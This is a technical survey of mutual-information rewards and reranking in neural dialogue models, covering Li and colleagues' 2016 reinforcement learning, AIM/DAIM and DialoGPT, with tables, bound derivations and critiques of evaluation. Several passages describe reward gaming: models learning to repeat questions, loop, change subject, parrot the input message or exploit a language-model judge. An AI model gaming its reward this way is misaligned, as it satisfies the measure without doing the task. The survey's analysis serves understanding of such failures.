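| Semantic coherence | −1.3 | −7.0 |
| Weighted sum without coherence | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum with coherence | −0.25 | −2.60 |

The reply about horses wins on the first two scores but loses by a wide margin once coherence is included. An incoherent reply can still win overall, because the other two scores have no upper limit. With these weights, a two-point gain in either one offsets a one-point loss in coherence.

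### Results

Li and colleagues compared the full model, trained in both stages, with a likelihood baseline and a mutual-information reranker like the one from 2015. They simulated conversations from 1,000 test messages, limiting each conversation to fewer than eight turns, and counted the turns before it broke down.

| | Likelihood baseline | Mutual-information reranker | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
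| Simulated turns | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct-1 | .0062 | .011 | .017 |
| Distinct-2 | .015 | .031 | .041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The distinct-n scores are the best evidence that training changed the model in a way that reranking cannot. The full model used ordinary beam search with a beam size of 10 and without reranking, yet its distinct-2 was about a third higher than the reranker's, because training had made varied replies likely enough for an ordinary search to find.

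Li and colleagues put the BLEU scores in a footnote because they no longer aimed to predict the most probable reply. The full model scored lower than the reranker and slightly higher than the baseline. As in 2015, single-reference scores this low are weak evidence for or against the full model.

Crowd workers compared the full model with the reranker in three tests. Two tests covered single replies, with 500 items each, and the third covered 200 pairs of five-turn simulated conversations. Three workers judged each item.

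| Question to the judges | Full model better | Reranker better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to respond to? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The 4-point difference in the quality of single replies could be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 4.4 points even if all 1,500 judgments were independent. Li and colleagues say they expected this result because they had optimised for the course of the conversation rather than the next reply.

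The gap in ease of answering is much larger, but the team had trained the model to do something close to what this test measures. *Teaching Machines to Converse* reproduces the workers' instructions, which promised a bonus to those whose results for the same task were consistent. A worker who wants to agree with two others has reason to rely on an obvious cue, such as a question at the end of a reply, and the full model produced many such questions.

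The preference for the full model's conversations is far too large to be chance. But the same model produced both sides of each conversation, so no person took part. The reranker's conversations also broke down after 3.40 turns on average, so judges who read five turns would often have seen it repeat itself or produce a stock phrase. Much of the 72% may therefore come from the full model avoiding such breakdowns, which is an improvement, but a narrower one than better conversation in general.

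### The missing comparisons

The experiment does not show how well mutual information works as a reward. Li and colleagues report no results for the stage-one model, so they do not compare training on the score with reranking by it. They state that the full model benefits from its mutual-information training, but the system they call "mutual information" in the results is the reranker. They also did not train stage two without the coherence reward, or with it alone, so the gains over the reranker could come from any of the three rewards or from their combination.

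*Learning as Conversation* (2022) later tested rewards separately in a "teacher" bot trained to convey information. One reward was for how much information the bot covered, and the other was for coherence. Rewarding only coverage made the bot so incoherent that it did worse than the baseline, while rewarding only coherence led to coherent but not very informative replies. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to combine a coherence reward with others, but it doesn't show how much their mutual-information term contributed.

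Another problem is that the count of simulated turns overlaps with the reward. A conversation ended when an agent produced one of eight listed dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same agent shared more than 80% of their words. The first rule closely resembles the ease-of-answering reward, and the second resembles information flow. The team had trained only the full model on those rewards, so a higher count shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for. A dull reply that is not on the list does not end a conversation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that phrase matching misses some dull replies and flags some acceptable ones, but they found that it worked well in practice.

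Xu, Wu and Wu (2018) tested the 2016 model independently in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*. They rebuilt it by completing publicly available code and trained it on conversations from a Chinese web forum, using a new list of eight dull replies. The list includes "Are you a man or a woman?", so what counts as dull depends on the data. Three native speakers rated replies 0 (unusable), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (informative and interesting).

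| Model | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood model | 47.8% | 47.8% | 4.4% |
| Rebuilt 2016 model | 39.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% |
| Likelihood model with a random component | 34.9% | 47.1% | 18.0% |

The rebuilt model's single replies were clearly better than a plain likelihood model's, a comparison the 2016 judges did not make. But the model in the last row did better still without reinforcement learning. It draws a random vector for each reply before choosing the words, which adds another source of variety.

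Xu and colleagues also measured conversation length without a dull-phrase rule. They stopped a simulated conversation only when its turns became too similar or it reached 20 turns. The rebuilt model averaged 4.36 turns, and its conversations "quickly converge to loops". In one, after a mention of Shanghai, both copies produced "I come from Shanghai too". The model averaged 4.54 turns in 500 conversations with human testers. Xu and colleagues rebuilt the model while proposing a rival, so these figures may understate the original's performance. Still, they suggest that the training postponed loops by a turn or two at most.

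Length is also a doubtful measure of quality in conversations with people. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, trained models in simulated conversations and then had crowd workers chat with them. One model, trained with policy gradient on individual words as in the 2016 work, received a reward for asking questions and learned to repeat a single question. Users gave it the lowest quality rating of the ten models in that comparison, 2.39 out of 7, yet their chats with it were the longest, with an average length of 12.98 against 10.66 to 12.36 for the others. Users may keep typing in the hope of a sensible answer.

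### Questions, loops and changes of subject

Li and colleagues observed that the full model tended to end its replies with a question. Four of the nine sample replies they print from it do so, compared with one of the reranker's. To "How old are you?" the reranker produced "I'm 16" and the full model "I'm 16, why are you asking?". To "What's your full name?" the full model produced "What's yours?" without giving a name.

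The ease-of-answering reward is the most likely cause of the model ending its turns with questions, but the case is weakened by the fact that questions can also attract dull replies. The 2015 baseline gave a dull reply to "what is your name?", and in one of the simulated conversations from 2016, the full model replied to "What made you think so?" with "I don't know what you are talking about". The mutual-information reward could also favour ending with a question, because "why are you asking?" is a strong clue that the preceding turn was a question. Settling the cause would require training with each reward separately.

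A tendency to ask questions need not make a conversation worse. When Saleh and colleagues applied their question reward to a vector representing the whole reply, as well as to its words, the resulting model received the highest quality rating in the comparison, 3.27. The other model used the same reward, so its problem came from how training had satisfied that reward.

Models trained with newer rewards have developed similar behaviors. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes dialogue models trained with another language model as the judge. The models learned to ask superfluous clarifying questions, repeat recent turns word for word and write at excessive length. Better filtering and a reward based on length prevented some of these behaviors but led to others. The behaviors were less effective against a much stronger judge, which the researchers had not used for training because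 of its cost.

The full model also fell into loops that the information-flow reward does not detect. In Li and colleagues' example, one copy produced "Daniel", the other "How old are you?", and the first "Twelve. What's your name?". The other then produced "Daniel", and the three lines repeated with the roles exchanged. With three lines and two speakers, neither copy produces the same line twice in a row, and each repeats a line only after six turns.

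The information flow reward compares a turn only with the same agent's previous one, so it doesn't specifically penalize this loop. The training conversations had at most five turns, too few for either copy to repeat an earlier line of its own. The coherence reward may even encourage the loop, since "What's your name?" is easy to predict from "Daniel". The rule for ending test conversations also compares only an agent's consecutive turns, so it would count the loop as a conversation that ran to the limit.

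Li and colleagues attribute these loops to the short history available to the model. Beam search returns the same reply whenever the input is the same, so if the model sees only the last two turns, once two consecutive turns recur, everything after them does too. With a longer memory, repetition is no longer guaranteed, but the model may still tend to repeat itself. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) found that many conversations between two large language models became repetitive after some steps, in a setup where the models also had no shared memory.

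As a third side effect, the full model sometimes moved to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. The trade-off follows from the reward, because changing the subject is an easy way for the model to make a turn differ from its last one. Xu and colleagues measured a similar effect in their model, which decides whether to keep or change the subject before it writes a reply. They trained that decision in simulated conversations, with a reward weighted about two thirds on conversation length and one third on relevance. The share of simulated conversations with a change of subject rose from 65.4% to 94.4%, and average length rose from 7.36 to 7.87 turns. The share of replies that judges rated unusable also rose, from 27.9% to 34.1%. With people, the trained model's conversations were considerably shorter than in simulation,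 averaging 5.58 turns.

Li and colleagues concede that a hand-written reward cannot cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that a system should ideally learn from rewards given by people. *Teaching Machines to Converse* adds that human rewards are costly and hard to scale. It instead takes the reward from a network trained to tell human dialogue from machine dialogue.

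## Mutual information combined with an adversarial critic (2018)

The adversarial reward comes from Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. Alongside the dialogue model, they trained a second network, called a discriminator or critic, to estimate the probability that a person wrote a given reply, and used that probability as the policy-gradient reward. In this process, known as adversarial training, the two networks learn in turns, so the critic keeps adapting to the dialogue model's latest replies.

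But people do say "I don't know", so a reply can pass as human and still be generic. In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) combined a critic with a mutual-information reward, a method they called Adversarial Information Maximization (AIM). Four of the seven researchers had worked on the 2015 reranker.

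### Informativeness and diversity

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between varied replies and informative ones, a distinction they think the 2015 work blurred. A model can vary its wording while giving no information about the message, for example by alternating between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you". It can also be informative but always the same, replying "I like music" every time and never "I like jazz".

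Mutual information treats these two faults differently, as one can see by writing it in terms of entropy:

mutual information = H(T) − H(T|S)

H(T) is the entropy of the model's replies overall, and H(T|S) is the entropy that remains once the message is known. Suppose a model picks at random among four ways of saying "I don't know", whatever the message. Both entropies are 2 bits, so their difference, the mutual information, is zero. Now suppose the model has one fixed reply for each of four equally common topics. H(T) is still 2 bits but H(T|S) is zero, so the mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum for a model with four replies.

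Mutual information therefore penalizes varied ways of saying "I don't know" but does not reward varying the reply to the same message. If the model starts to alternate between "I like jazz" and "I like opera" when asked about music, both entropies rise by the same amount, so the mutual information does not change. A model that replied "I like music" to every message would have no mutual information, so the fault in that example must be giving the reply to every message of a certain kind. Zhang and colleagues expected the critic to encourage the missing variety, because human replies vary and a model that repeats itself is easy to tell from a person.

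### The variational lower bound

The 2015 reranker scored individual replies. To train a model on mutual information, one needs its average over the replies that the model itself produces. In what follows, S is a message from the data, T is the forward model's reply, and p describes such pairs. By definition,

mutual information = average of log [ p(S|T) / p(S) ]

The logarithm of the ratio splits into two parts. The average of −log p(S) is H(S), the entropy of the messages, which gives

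mutual information = H(S) + average of log p(S|T)

Nobody can compute p(S|T) exactly, because that would take the probability of the reply after every possible message. The backward model provides an estimate, q(S|T), which enters the formula if we divide by it and multiply by it again:

log p(S|T) = log [ p(S|T) / q(S|T) ] + log q(S|T)

The average of the first term on the right is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the estimated ones. It measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It cannot be negative. The logarithm of any number x is at most x − 1, so the average of log (q/p) under p is at most the sum of q minus the sum of p over the possible messages, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. KL divergence is this average with the sign reversed. Putting everything together,

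mutual information = H(S) + average KL divergence + average of log q(S|T)

and leaving out the KL divergence can only make the right-hand side smaller:

mutual information ≥ H(S) + average of log q(S|T)

This is the variational lower bound. H(S) depends only on the messages, so training raises the bound by raising the average of log q(S|T), the log-probability that the backward model assigns to the actual message.

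Barber and Agakov proposed this bound in *The IM Algorithm* (2003) for noisy communication channels, such as a mobile network in which several phones transmit at once. An encoder turns the input into a signal, and a decoder tries to recover the input from it. In AIM, the forward model is the encoder and the backward model is the decoder.

### What makes the bound loose

The gap between the bound and the true mutual information is the average KL divergence between the true conditional distribution and the backward model's estimate of it, as *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) also states. The worse the estimate, the looser the bound. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which applies the same bound to reward models, states that the gap closes only when the estimate equals the true conditional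 probability for practically every pair that occurs.

If four messages are equally likely and the forward model gives each one a different reply, the reply identifies the message with certainty, so the true mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. The bound depends on how much probability the backward model gives to the correct message.

| Backward probability of the correct message | Lower bound | Gap |
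|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | −0.92 | 2.30 |

At 0.25, the backward model does no better than chance, so the bound is zero even when the replies are perfectly informative. At 0.1, the bound is negative, which is still valid but useless because mutual information is never below zero.

The bound can also rise without any change in the replies, because the backward model gets better at guessing the message. But it never exceeds the true mutual information. The backward model's probabilities must sum to one over all possible messages, so it can give the correct message a high probability on average only if the replies identify their messages. This partly answers the worry that a forward model might exploit errors in the backward model. Such errors can distort the reward for single replies, but a high average over fresh messages shows that the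 replies carry information about their messages.

Bad replies can still have high mutual information with the input. Barber and Agakov show that raising their bound on mutual information also raises a lower bound on the probability of reconstructing the input correctly. Correct reconstruction is the purpose of a communication channel, but in conversation, rewarding it favours replies that repeat the input.

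Zhang and colleagues criticise the 2015 score because its weight λ, which experimenters choose by hand, makes it differ from true mutual information. Their bound has no such weight. Its remaining term, log q(S|T), is the 2015 score at λ = 1, which does not reward plausibility, so AIM needs something other than the information reward to keep the replies sensible.

### The critic and the training

AIM's critic uses one network to turn the message into a vector and another to do the same for the reply. Its score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. For each message, the critic scores both the human reply and the forward model's reply. The critic is trained to widen the gap between the two scores, and the forward model is trained to narrow it.

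This design should discourage the forward model from copying the message as its reply. If one network embedded both the message and the reply, a copy would always get a cosine of 1. Separate networks can give it a lower score, and if the forward model produces copies during training, the critic can learn to score them low because people rarely reply that way.

The forward model learns from the information reward, log q(S|T), by policy gradient, with the average reward as the baseline. The backward model learns at the same time to assign a higher probability to the actual message given the generated reply. Barber and Agakov had proposed the same split, improving the encoder while the decoder stays fixed and then refitting the decoder. Refitting matters because a backward model trained only on human replies may misjudge generated ones. However, two networks that learn together could settle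 on a code that identifies messages perfectly but means nothing to a person.

Zhang and colleagues trained the forward model on the critic's score without using policy gradient. Normally a network picks one word at each step, and a tiny change in its weights usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the score doesn't show how to adjust the weights. They replaced the chosen word with a blend of all words, made up almost entirely of the most likely one. The blend changes smoothly with the weights, so training can trace the critic's score back through the reply to those weights. The only randomness is a noise vector added to the encoded message, which makes the updates less erratic than sampling each word does. The same approach would have worked for the information reward, but it needed too much memory, because the calculation would have run through every step of both the backward and the forward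 model.

The full objective adds the critic's term to the information term, which has a weight of 0.1. The method therefore still depends on a hand-set weight, though in a different place. Zhang and colleagues also included ordinary likelihood training, weighted at 0.001, to keep training stable.

Li, Monroe and colleagues explained in 2017 why adversarial training needs regular updates on human replies. Without them, their model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts human replies, rose sharply after a few hours. If the dialogue model gets worse by accident, the critic classifies all its replies as artificial and rewards none of them. The model then gets a signal that its replies are bad but no example of a good one, and it has almost no chance of finding one by random sampling. The updates provide good examples that help it recover.

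### Training the backward model to be less bland

A backward model is trained on the same conversations as a forward model and can develop the same fault, assigning high probability to the same few messages whatever the reply. Its estimate then barely depends on the reply, so informative replies get little more reward than generic ones, as in the row of the table where the backward model is only guessing.

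A second version, dual AIM (DAIM), treats the two directions alike. The backward model writes messages for human replies, and the critic, which both directions share, compares them with the real messages. A second information reward measures how well the forward model recovers the human reply from the backward model's message.

Zhang and colleagues argue that DAIM should also make replies more diverse because, with the backward model fixed, the second information reward raises H(T). This does not follow. In that part of the objective, the replies come from people and the messages from the backward model, so the forward model cannot change the entropy of either. The term instead trains the forward model by likelihood on human replies paired with machine-written messages. These extra training pairs may well help, but not by raising H(T).

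In the paper's published NIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer doubted that the dual objective was necessary. The reviewer proposed scoring how well a reply fits its own message and dividing by the sum of the reply's scores for all the messages in the training batch. The reward would then depend on how well the reply identifies its message within the batch, and no network would have to generate the message word by word. The reviewer also asked what the backward model could learn when a reply is much shorter than its message. The reply "Twenty-five" may reveal that someone asked about age, but not how a forty-word message phrased the question. Much of log q(S|T) for a long message therefore reflects details that no sensible reply could reveal.

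### Results on Reddit and Twitter

The main experiment used 2 million message-reply pairs from Reddit, with 2,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the 2015 reranker, MMI-bidi, on the same network architecture as their own models and kept its beam size of 200. They also trained a version with the critic but without the information reward.

Besides distinct-n, they reported the entropy of four-word sequences, because distinct-n ignores how often each sequence appears. If a model produces 100 words using only two different ones, distinct-1 is 0.02 whether each appears 50 times or one appears 99 times. Entropy is higher when each appears 50 times.

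| Reddit | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood baseline | 1.85 | .040 | .153 | 6.81 |
| Reranking | 1.87 | .046 | .127 | 7.14 |
| Critic only | 1.83 | .052 | .199 | 7.86 |
| AIM | 2.04 | .050 | .205 | 8.01 |
| DAIM | 1.93 | .054 | .220 | 8.13 |
| Human replies | – | .129 | .616 | 9.57 |

The critic accounts for most of the added variety. It raised distinct-2 from .153 to .199 on its own, and adding the information reward raised it only to .205. The information reward had a clearer effect on BLEU and the other measures of similarity to the human reply, which is roughly how the two parts were designed to work. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues credit the information objective with the gains over reranking in all three of their systems, although the critic-only system has no such objective. Even DAIM's distinct-2 was little more than a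 third of the human figure.

The reranker's distinct-2 fell below the baseline, although its distinct-1 and entropy rose. This is surprising because reranking more than doubled distinct-2 in 2015. It happened possibly because the rebuilt reranker chose longer replies padded with common phrases, as one of its sample replies suggests. Whatever the reason, the rebuilt reranker may have been a weaker system to compare against than the original.

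The results are more mixed on Twitter, where the models learned from 7 million conversations. DAIM again had the highest distinct-2, at .137, compared with .105 for reranking and .084 for the baseline. AIM reached only .092, below both reranking and the critic alone (.102). AIM had the best BLEU, at .85, followed by DAIM at .81 and reranking at .80. A NIPS reviewer called the improvements minor and noted that AIM and DAIM trade informativeness against diversity, without evidence that changing the weight could adjust the balance. Another reviewer regretted that the team had not tested on established datasets, such as those from the 2015 work, and had not shown its cosine critic to be better than other designs.

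AIM took about 2.5 times as long to train as the baseline, DAIM 3.5 times, and the critic alone 1.7 times. However, a trained model does not need the backward model when it replies, whereas the reranker has to generate and score a long list of candidates for every message. Zhang and colleagues limited their test set to 2,000 messages because reranking was slow. For a system that answers many messages, the time saved on replies could exceed the extra training time.

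### What the human preference supports

For the human test, crowd workers compared pairs of systems on 600 randomly chosen Reddit messages, with seven judges for each pair of replies. They judged informativeness and relevance (how closely the reply was tied to the message) separately. A reply like "Yes" can be relevant without being informative. Each cell gives the first system's share of preferences, then the second's.

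| Comparison | Informativeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| DAIM and reranking | 51.6% to 48.4% | 49.7% to 50.3% |
| AIM and reranking | 50.4% to 49.6% | 49.9% to 50.1% |
| Reranking and baseline | 51.0% to 49.0% | 51.8% to 48.2% |
| Critic only and baseline | 51.3% to 48.7% | 50.8% to 49.2% |
| AIM and baseline | 52.2% to 47.8% | 50.8% to 49.2% |
| DAIM and baseline | 53.2% to 46.8% | 52.5% to 47.5% |
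| Human and DAIM | 61.5% to 38.5% | 60.0% to 40.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.00001 for the preference for DAIM over reranking on informativeness. That value is hard to reproduce from the published shares. Six hundred messages and seven judges make 4,200 judgments. If each judgment was a vote for one system, a split of 51.6 to 48.4 would have a p-value of about 0.04, or higher if judges of the same message tended to agree. The reported value could be right if the judges called ties about three quarters of the time, since ties reduce the random variation.

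Even if the difference is real, it is small. Judges would favour DAIM in about 52 of 100 comparisons and reranking in the other 48, and they saw no difference in relevance. Someone chatting with both systems would probably not notice the difference. Judges preferred human replies to DAIM's by 23 points, about seven times DAIM's 3.2-point lead over reranking.

AIM's result is more relevant than DAIM's to whether to train on mutual information or only rerank by it, because DAIM also adds the second direction. AIM's lead of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The judges did not compare AIM with the critic alone, but against the baseline AIM got 52.2% and the critic alone got 51.3%, a difference that could also be chance. The human judgments therefore give no clear evidence that the information reward made replies more informative, which was its purpose.

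Reranking beat the baseline by only 2 points, apparently much less than in 2015. The earlier judges' instructions may explain part of the difference, and the data and networks also differed.

The sample replies suggest why the preferences were so close. When someone on Reddit asked whether the other person had their missing socks too, DAIM replied "Check your pants", which is specific and funny. Reranking produced "I don't have socks, but I have no idea what you're talking about", which starts specifically but ends with a stock phrase. When someone asked why a company's phones were so poor and whether this wasn't against "the Japanese code", DAIM replied "Because they aren't available in Japan". The word "Japan" helps a backward model identify the message, but the reply doesn't address the phones' quality. When someone asked why a man would throw a lighter at another person, AIM replied "Though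 he didn't use a potato", while reranking gave "Why wouldn't he?". AIM's reply is less generic, but many people would prefer the reranked one.

This problem also arose with a later method built on the same combination. *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation* (2020) reports a test on 120 dialogue histories in which judges found its method's replies more coherent and meaningful than those of a maximum-mutual-information model. In one of the paper's examples, the maximum-mutual-information model's reply was more connected to the conversation than a third system's but suited it less, because the reply stated a preference that nobody had asked about.

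Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the critic and no information reward, but not one with the information reward and no critic. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much the critic and the likelihood term limited the effect of the information reward. A year later, the DialoGPT team trained a model on that reward without a critic, and it collapsed into repeating its input.

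## DialoGPT: the score as a selector and as a reward (2019)

Five of the nine members of Microsoft's *DialoGPT* team had worked on AIM. The team used the same backward score to choose among finished replies and, separately, as a reward in training. Judges preferred the chosen replies to the plain model's, but the model trained with the reward learned to repeat the message it was answering.

DialoGPT is a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, a transformer language model. A transformer can look back at every earlier word directly, whereas the recurrent networks in the earlier experiments carried a running summary. The team trained DialoGPT on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, joining the turns of each conversation into one text so that the model writes a reply by continuing the text. To make the data less bland, they dropped replies that consisted mostly of very common three-word sequences, about 1%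 of the total.

### Choosing among 16 samples

For each message, a forward model with 345 million parameters generated 16 replies by top-K sampling, which draws each next word at random from the K most likely ones (here K = 10). A backward model of the same size then computed the probability of the message given each reply, and the system kept the reply for which this probability was highest. The selection did not use the forward probability, so it is equivalent to the 2015 score at λ = 1, and only the sampling step kept the replies plausible.

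The team tested the systems on 6,000 Reddit messages with several reference replies each.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-2 | Entropy | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 4.56 | 26.3% | 9.12 | 12.2 |
| Plain model, beam search | 7.92 | 48.74% | 10.48 | 11.3 |
| Reranking of 16 samples | 3.94 | 45.55% | 11.25 | 17.2 |
| Human replies | 7.48 | 63.0% | 10.99 | 13.1 |

Reranking raised distinct-2 from 26.3% to 45.55%, while BLEU fell from 4.56 to 3.94. The fall in BLEU is weak evidence that the replies became less appropriate, because two other measures of similarity to the references rose, including one that gives more credit for matching rare word sequences.

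The gain in variety is also hard to attribute to mutual information alone. The team describes the plain model's output as greedy, while the reranker chose among random samples, which are already more varied. A fair comparison would include a system that picks one of the 16 samples at random, but the team doesn't report one. Beam search, which uses no backward model, scored higher than reranking on both BLEU and distinct-2.

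### What the judges preferred

Crowd workers compared pairs of systems on 2,000 of the messages. For each pair of replies, three judges chose which was more relevant, which was more informative and which was more likely to come from a person. Each cell gives the first system's share of preferences, then the second's. The remaining judgments were ties.

| Comparison | Relevance | Informativeness | Human-likeness |
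|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking and plain model | 52% to 40% | 54% to 41% | 54% to 41% |
| Reranking and human | 48% to 43% | 50% to 46% | 50% to 46% |
| Plain model and human | 45% to 47% | 45% to 51% | 45% to 50% |
| Beam search and plain model | 40% to 50% | 40% to 54% | 40% to 54% |

The margins over the plain model are much wider than the 2 points by which reranking beat the baseline in the AIM experiment. Better candidates may be one reason, since sixteen random samples from a strong model probably differ more in content than 200 near-identical replies from a beam search.

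Judges even preferred the reranked replies to those people had written, by 4 or 5 points. The team did not expect this and suggests that many of the human replies were erratic or depended on internet memes the judges didn't know. One judge objected that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not seem human. The result therefore reflects how Reddit comments come across to strangers more than it reflects the model's conversational skill. The team also suspects that the deliberately clear-cut examples it used to train judges pushed the results towards the extremes.

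Length is a more serious confound. The reranked replies averaged 17.2 words and the plain model's 12.2, and a longer reply has more room to be informative. The judges' preferences closely followed length. They put the reranked replies first, then the human ones (13.1 words), then the plain model's, then those from beam search (11.3 words). The exception is a larger model with 762 million parameters, which tied with the plain model although its replies were a word shorter. Reranking probably caused the extra length, because each added word can give another clue to the message and a selection rule with no forward term does not penalize longer replies. The team did not compare replies of equal length, so we cannot tell how much of the preference is due to length.

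Five members of the team later measured how well the backward score predicts which replies people prefer. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed judges 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and asked which they would rather send or receive. The preferred reply had the higher backward score in 54.8% of pairs, with a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 50% for guessing. This is close to the 2019 result, in which judges chose the reranked reply in about 57% of comparisons, leaving out ties.

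The score did far better at recognising which reply belonged to a message. Given one real reply and 19 random ones from DailyDialog, it ranked the real reply first 45.7% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the forward model. Given two Reddit comments written by people, it correctly predicted which would get more upvotes 56.0% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a rule based only on length. But length was the better predictor of which comment would get more direct replies (59.5% against 57.1%). These results suggest that a backward model can filter out irrelevant replies but helps little in choosing among relevant ones.

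### The same score as a reward

*DialoGPT* describes the reward experiment in a single paragraph without figures. The team sampled replies, rewarded each one with the backward probability of the message, and updated the model by policy gradient with the average reward as the baseline, following Zhang and colleagues. The reward rose steadily on validation data, but training "easily converges" to a model that just repeats the message. The paragraph does not include a learning curve, the share of replies that were copies, or the size of the model, so it is unknown how quickly or completely the model collapsed into copying.

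Adding an echo to the opening example shows why this happens. Suppose a person who is asked "What is your name?" has a 1% chance of repeating the question, and the backward model then identifies the message with probability 0.99.

| | "I don't know" | "My name is John" | "What is your name?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Backward probability | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
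| Log backward probability (λ = 1) | −1.39 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Score at λ = 0.5 | −1.15 | −0.92 | −2.31 |

The echo ranks last at λ = 0.5, because people rarely reply that way, but first at λ = 1. Training on the backward score alone would look successful at first, because "I don't know" gets the lowest reward and loses probability to "My name is John". Once nearly all samples are "My name is John", the average reward, which is the baseline, is about −0.22. That reply then no longer scores above the baseline, but an echo still scores 0.21 above it. Each sampled echo makes further echoes more likely, until the model produces nothing else.

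The paper writes the reward as the backward probability itself, whereas AIM used its logarithm. If this is not just shorthand, it would have strengthened the incentive to copy the message. A good reply to a long message might raise the message's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. This adds about 23 to the logarithmic reward but almost nothing to the plain one, which can be close to 1 for a copy.

The underlying problem is that the score counts information about the message, which the person who wrote the message already has. That person can learn from the reply only what they could not have predicted from their own message, and the average amount of this is the entropy H(T|S). Mutual information is H(T) − H(T|S), so it subtracts the information that is new to them. This subtraction is useful because it penalizes random babble, which is also unpredictable. But it does not penalize a reply that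 echoes the message, because an echo is perfectly predictable and therefore contains nothing new.

### The transformer explanation

The team hypothesized, but did not test, that the collapse occurred because transformers' "strong model representation power" may trap them in local optima. By contrast, they had not observed parroting when training recurrent networks.

A local optimum is a solution that beats its neighbours but not the best solution elsewhere, and parroting doesn't seem to be one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reinforcement learning on a reward alone has its optimum where the model puts all its probability on the highest-reward output. For the backward score, an echo is at or near that maximum. The mutual information between messages and replies can never exceed H(S), the entropy of the messages,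 and a model that copies every message reaches it. A better search would therefore not have escaped parroting, since there was nothing better to find. (Other solutions can tie with it, such as writing each message backwards, but these are no more use to anyone.)

The part about representational power is more plausible as an explanation of how easily a model reaches the optimum. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings, while models that compress their input into a fixed-size state are fundamentally limited at copying. AIM's forward model compressed the message into one fixed-length vector before writing the reply, so it would rarely sample an exact copy for policy gradient to reinforce. Its backward model had the same design, so it may not have recognised a copy with near certainty either. Applying the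 result to AIM is an inference, because Jelassi and colleagues tested newer architectures.

However, the 2018 and 2019 experiments differ in more than architecture. AIM had a critic, which could learn to score copies low, and a small share of likelihood training on human replies. The paragraph in *DialoGPT* mentions neither. The 2016 coherence reward included a forward term. Separating these causes would require training a transformer with the critic or a recurrent network without it, and the team reports neither run.

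The missing safeguards seem to be the better explanation. Without them, the objective favours copying regardless of the architecture, and a weaker network avoids it only because it can't copy well.

### Why selection was safer

The reranker used the same λ = 1 score and did not collapse, because choosing among a few samples can change a model's behaviour only so much. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that keeping the best of n samples moves the distribution of replies away from the original by a KL divergence of at most

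log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value, is only an upper bound. The bound can be loose. For example, if a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many samples one draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way.

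For 16 samples, the bound is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). In the example, a model that always echoed would be log(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, from the original model, which is farther than selection among 16 samples can reach with any score.

Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probability that selection returns a particular reply, provided no two replies have the same score. It is the chance that all n samples score no higher than that reply, minus the chance that all n score strictly lower. The echo has the highest score, so the first chance is 1. The second is the chance that none of the 16 samples is an echo, which is 0.99¹⁶, or 0.85. The system would therefore send an echo 15% of the time. If "My name is John" has the second-highest score, the system would send it with probability 0.99¹⁶ − 0.79¹⁶, or 83%.

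An echo rate of 15% is still high, and it rises to 63% with 100 samples and almost 100% with 1,000. Echoes stay rare only if the list is short and the forward model seldom produces them, because selecting among n samples can multiply a reply's probability by at most n. If the forward model echoed once in a million replies, the best of 16 would be an echo at most 16 times in a million. Top-K sampling also helps, because it excludes a copy as soon as one of its words falls outside the ten most likely. The *DialoGPT* team did not count echoes among the reranked replies, but judges found those replies more relevant, which would be unlikely if echoes had been common.

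### What a KL penalty would do

The team left "regularized" training, which restrains the model during reinforcement learning, to future work. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's reply probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Such penalties were not new in 2019, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers applied them to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular.

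For a given message, let p(T|S) be the starting model's probability of a reply and q(T) the trained model's. The penalised objective is the average, over replies from the trained model, of

log p(S|T) − β log [ q(T) / p(T|S) ]

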